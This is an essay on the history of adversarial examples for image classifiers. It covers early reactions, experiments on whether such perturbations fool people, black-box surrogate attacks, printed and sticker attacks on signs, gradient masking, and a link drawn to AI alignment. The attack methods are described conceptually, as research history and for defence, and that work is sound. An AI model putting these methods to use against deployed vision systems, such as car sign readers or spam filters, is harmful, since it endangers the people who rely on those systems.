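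Many Slashdot readers were calmer. One wrote that people who worked with neural networks had long suspected something of the kind, and that it was only slightly surprising to see non-linear classifiers behave non-linearly. (Seven months later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks were vulnerable because they were too linear.) The same reader thought the important questions were the size and density of the blind spots. If they were small and scattered, a vision system could compensate by ignoring brief changes in an object's label. Another reader compared the errors to mistaking a paper bag for a dog until a second glance, and said a car's camera would provide that second view within milliseconds.

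Perturbations like those of 2013 often stop working when someone crops the image, so it was reasonable to expect that movement would defeat them too. That expectation fails when an attacker plans for movement. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reproduces two examples from 2017: a picture of a cat that a network still labels as a computer after geometric changes to the image, and a patch designed to make a network classify images as a toaster from several viewpoints.

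The worry about self-driving cars was also hypothetical in 2014. One Slashdot reader had taken a course on robotic cars from Sebastian Thrun, the main figure behind Google's project, and recalled no mention of neural networks. As far as he could tell, Google's cars detected obstacles with lasers and avoided them by fixed rules.

In June, KDnuggets published *Does Deep Learning Have Deep Flaws?* by Ran Bi, a master's student at New York University. Bi asked readers to imagine such blind spots in criminal detection, security devices or banking, and wondered whether the human brain had them too. The paper's other finding was about random combinations of hidden units, but Bi misreported it as showing that networks correctly classify randomly distorted images.

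### Lipton's reply

The same website, KDnuggets, later published a rebuttal, *(Deep Learning's Deep Flaws)'s Deep Flaws*, by Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego. Lipton discussed the 2013 paper and the unrecognizable images of Nguyen and colleagues. He thought the results were shocking only to people who expected these networks to have human-like cognition, and he argued that nearly all machine-learning algorithms had the same weakness.

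Lipton's conclusion was sound, but his examples were weak. He wrote that in a logistic regression with thousands of features, someone could push one feature to an extreme value, and a person who saw only a few of them might not notice. He acknowledged that pixels are different because their values have limits. The 2013 paper contained better evidence, since a distortion of 0.062 made a linear classifier misclassify every MNIST training digit. Goodfellow later said that his group had fooled every model it tested, including nearest neighbour, which gives an image the label of the most similar training example.

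Simpler models share this weakness, but it was still serious in deep networks because companies were starting to use them for vision and researchers had expected them to be stable under small changes to their input.

Lipton also doubted the practical danger, because computing the perturbation requires access to the model. A spammer might test which emails Google's filter blocks, but would be unlikely to get access to the filter itself.

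His article started a discussion in the comments with Goodfellow and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who had supervised Goodfellow's doctorate. The site's editor, Gregory Piatetsky, thought the discussion deserved a wider audience and asked Goodfellow to expand his remarks into an article. Bengio later told Douglas Heaven, for the 2019 *Nature* article *Why Deep-Learning AIs Are so Easy to Fool*, that everyone in the field knew these systems sometimes made stupid mistakes, but that this was "a type of mistake we would not have imagined would happen". He thought the underlying problem was that networks lack a good way to pick out what matters in an image. People still see a lion in a doctored picture because they look for ears, a tail and a mane.

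### Goodfellow's list of myths

In a 2015 article, Goodfellow listed eight myths about adversarial examples and answered each one, though some of his answers have held up better than others.

Goodfellow disputed the myth that adversarial examples don't matter because they don't occur in practice. He agreed that they were very unlikely to occur naturally, but argued that training on them makes a model more accurate on ordinary images, as it had on MNIST. This turned out not to hold in general, since adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on photographs. He also argued that some systems, such as spam filters, have real adversaries, and this has become the usual justification for the research.

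Another myth was that adversarial examples are hard to find because they occur in small pockets. Goodfellow replied that most arbitrary points in the input space are misclassified, and gave the example of a network that confidently labelled about 70% of random noise images as horses. This is evidence of overconfidence far from the training data, but it is weak evidence about images close to a real photograph, because noise has no correct class and an adversarial example starts from an image that the network classifies correctly. Tabacof and Valle and, much later, Paiton and colleagues did find broad misclassified regions near images in the networks they tested, so his conclusion was correct for those networks.

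The last myth on the list was that nobody knows whether the human brain makes similar mistakes. Goodfellow argued that we know it doesn't, because adversarial examples transfer between models. If our brains made the same kind of mistake, the examples that fool networks would be optical illusions for us, and they aren't.

### Experiments on people

Goodfellow's argument has a gap, because people who aren't fooled by images computed on a network could still have other weaknesses that a search on a network would never find. When Shalizi discussed the 2013 paper with his reading group in 2014, he asked what adversarial examples for humans would look like and suggested an experiment on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

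Elsayed and colleagues, who included Goodfellow, made the task hard for people by showing them each image for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by random patterns. The 38 participants had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers computed the perturbations on ten networks at once, after adding to each a layer that blurs the image much as the eye does. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 grey levels, which is easy to see. As a control, participants also saw images with the same perturbations turned upside down. They made more mistakes when the perturbations were the right way up. Veerabadran and colleagues, in a report of an experiment with the same design, put the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points.

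The perturbation might have caused these mistakes by hiding important parts of the picture. Elsayed and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which both answers were wrong. For example, they might show an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and ask whether it was a cat or a dog. People chose the class the perturbation targeted more often than chance, so the perturbation was adding some information as well as degrading the image.

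People generally weren't fooled by these images when they had unlimited time. Elsayed and colleagues suggested two explanations. The brain has feedback connections that the networks lacked, and these might make people more robust when they have time to use them. Or people might still be highly vulnerable, but to perturbations that can't be found with networks so unlike the brain.

Veerabadran and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, found a tiny bias in people with unlimited time. With changes of two grey levels, people chose the image that the perturbation favoured 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that had not been used to make the perturbations chose that image 85.3% of the time.

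Perturbations affected people much more when researchers computed them on adversarially trained networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed people on Mechanical Turk each image for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. Perturbations from an ordinary network hardly affected their answers. With perturbations of the same size from an adversarially trained network, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers targeted a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

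Those figures are for an L2 distance of 30. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a distortion of about 0.077, or 20 grey levels. This is roughly 12 times the average for the images that fooled AlexNet in 2013, but still far less than the usual distance between two photographs. Random noise of that size doesn't change what people see.

It is less clear that these people were wrong. The perturbations from adversarially trained networks contain recognizable parts of the target animal, so someone who reports a bird may be describing the altered picture accurately. If so, the experiment exposes a problem with the usual assumption that a small L2 distance leaves an image's content unchanged. Elsayed and colleagues had already written that any attempt to fool people who have unlimited time would need a better standard of truth than what people say they see.

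Other experiments tested whether people can make sense of images that fool networks. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could often guess which label a network would give, even to images resembling television static, though this doesn't mean they would make the same mistake themselves. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović and colleagues, 2020) found that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied widely between people and images. It fell almost to chance in experiments that controlled for the choice of images and the answers on offer.

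Goodfellow was right that the perturbations that fool ordinary networks affect people far less, but wrong to infer that they don't affect people at all. His argument also could not rule out other small changes that do affect people strongly.

### From curiosity to security threat

Lipton's objection about access became much weaker within about a year. In 2015, Papernot and colleagues classified attackers on deep networks by their goals and knowledge, as security researchers had long done for spam filters. They then described an attack that needs no access to the target's weights. *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), an OpenAI blog post by Goodfellow, Papernot and others, explains that the attacker trains a surrogate model on the labels the target gives to chosen inputs. Biggio and colleagues had used a similar method against PDF detectors.

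Lipton's spammer can send emails and see which ones get through, which is exactly the kind of access this attack needs. Lowd and Meek had assumed the same access in 2005, but now deep learning researchers also began to ask what an attacker could do with an ordinary user's access.

The early attacks were also limited as a threat because they altered the numbers fed to a network. The change to the panda image was too small to survive in an 8-bit image file. In 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed adversarial examples on paper and photographed them with a phone. Some of the photographs still fooled a classifier, which labelled a washer as a safe in one case. An attacker might therefore only need to put something in front of a camera. The Slashdot reader's second glance was no longer an obvious protection, because some perturbations had survived the changes in lighting, angle and focus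 that a camera adds.

In February 2017, OpenAI warned that attackers might use stickers or paint to make a self-driving car read a stop sign as a "yield" sign. It also described attacks on programs that play video games. In Pong, a subtle perturbation made the program move its paddle down instead of up. Four days later, *When DNNs go wrong* (2017), a post on a blog about computer-science papers, recommended OpenAI's account and discussed the surrogate attack alongside the unrecognizable images of Nguyen and colleagues.

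Treating adversarial examples as a security problem also meant that a defence had to work against an attacker who knew about it. OpenAI gives the example of a classifier that reports only its top label and hides its probabilities. The attacker then has no gradient to follow, but the classifier still makes the same mistakes, and the attacker can find many of them using a surrogate model. OpenAI calls this kind of failed defence gradient masking. It reports that adversarial training and another leading defence both accidentally masked gradients to some extent, which made them look stronger than they were.

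Some security researchers did not yet see this work as part of their field. In *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”*, Carlini (2022) recalls a reviewer for a security conference who said that his and Wagner's paper on attacks was not a computer security paper.

The danger was still mostly hypothetical in 2019. Heaven opened his *Nature* article that year with a car that speeds through a junction because four small stickers make a stop sign look like a speed limit sign, then said that no such crash had happened. Researchers had, however, fooled a sign classifier with stickers. Heaven also wrote that Szegedy and colleagues had altered "a few pixels", a common misunderstanding. Their search made small changes to many pixels.

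### Whether attackers need invisible changes

The emphasis on tiny perturbations is hard to justify on security grounds. In 2018, Justin Gilmer and several co-authors argued that real attackers rarely need a change to be imperceptible. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign, for example, can cover the sign or take it down.

Attackers can also use visible changes effectively. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested models on photographs overlaid with geometric patterns, in a configuration that was among the most effective against some of them. Six people, choosing among ten classes with no time limit, still identified more than 93% of the images at every level of difficulty. The group was small, but the result suggests that a change can be obvious to people without confusing them.

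An attack's invisibility can matter when a person sees the same image as the machine. Heaven mentions work in which altered medical scans made a network wrongly detect cancer. A doctor might well look at the scan too, and a pattern of bright shapes would reveal the attack. Such cases are probably a minority.

A better reply is that small perturbations are useful to researchers, whether or not they are realistic attacks, because the correct answer is rarely in dispute. If a change is small enough, the picture still shows what it showed before, so a classifier that changes its answer has made a mistake. With larger changes, someone has to judge whether the picture still shows the same thing, as the experiments of Gaziv and colleagues demonstrate. Elsayed and colleagues consider it a misunderstanding to make imperceptibility part of the definition of an adversarial example. On this view, a limit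 on the size of the perturbation is a convenient way to keep the label fixed, and good results within that limit don't show that a system is secure.

### Later recognition

In 2024, ICLR, where Szegedy and colleagues had presented their paper, gave its first Test of Time award, for papers from 2013 and 2014. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" was the runner-up to a paper by Kingma and Welling that introduced the variational autoencoder, a type of generative model (ICLR, 2024). The organizers credited the runner-up with helping to start research on adversarial attacks and defences. They didn't mention its findings about hidden units, which Lipton had considered the main result.

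More recently, some researchers see adversarial examples as a small version of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. Salvatore and colleagues (2026) call them "a prototypical warmup problem of misalignment at the level of perception". OpenAI had made a similar connection in its 2017 post, calling adversarial examples a concrete safety problem that researchers could work on in the short term.

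Salvatore and colleagues base the comparison on the number of inputs a system has to handle correctly, only a tiny fraction of which are covered in training. They found that CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, has enormously broad classes, like the image classifiers they tested. The images they found that CLIP matched strongly to a given caption varied in more than 135,000 of the 150,528 possible dimensions, compared with about 20 for natural photographs. The result was much the same whether the caption described a bedroom or was a meaningless string of letters.

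They conclude that alignment in general may be even harder than making classifiers robust, which researchers have failed to do in more than ten years of trying. The comparison is only an analogy, and it leaves out that people often disagree about what a more general AI system should do. Its designers may therefore have no correct answer to train it towards, whereas everyone agrees how a classifier should label a slightly altered photograph of a dog.
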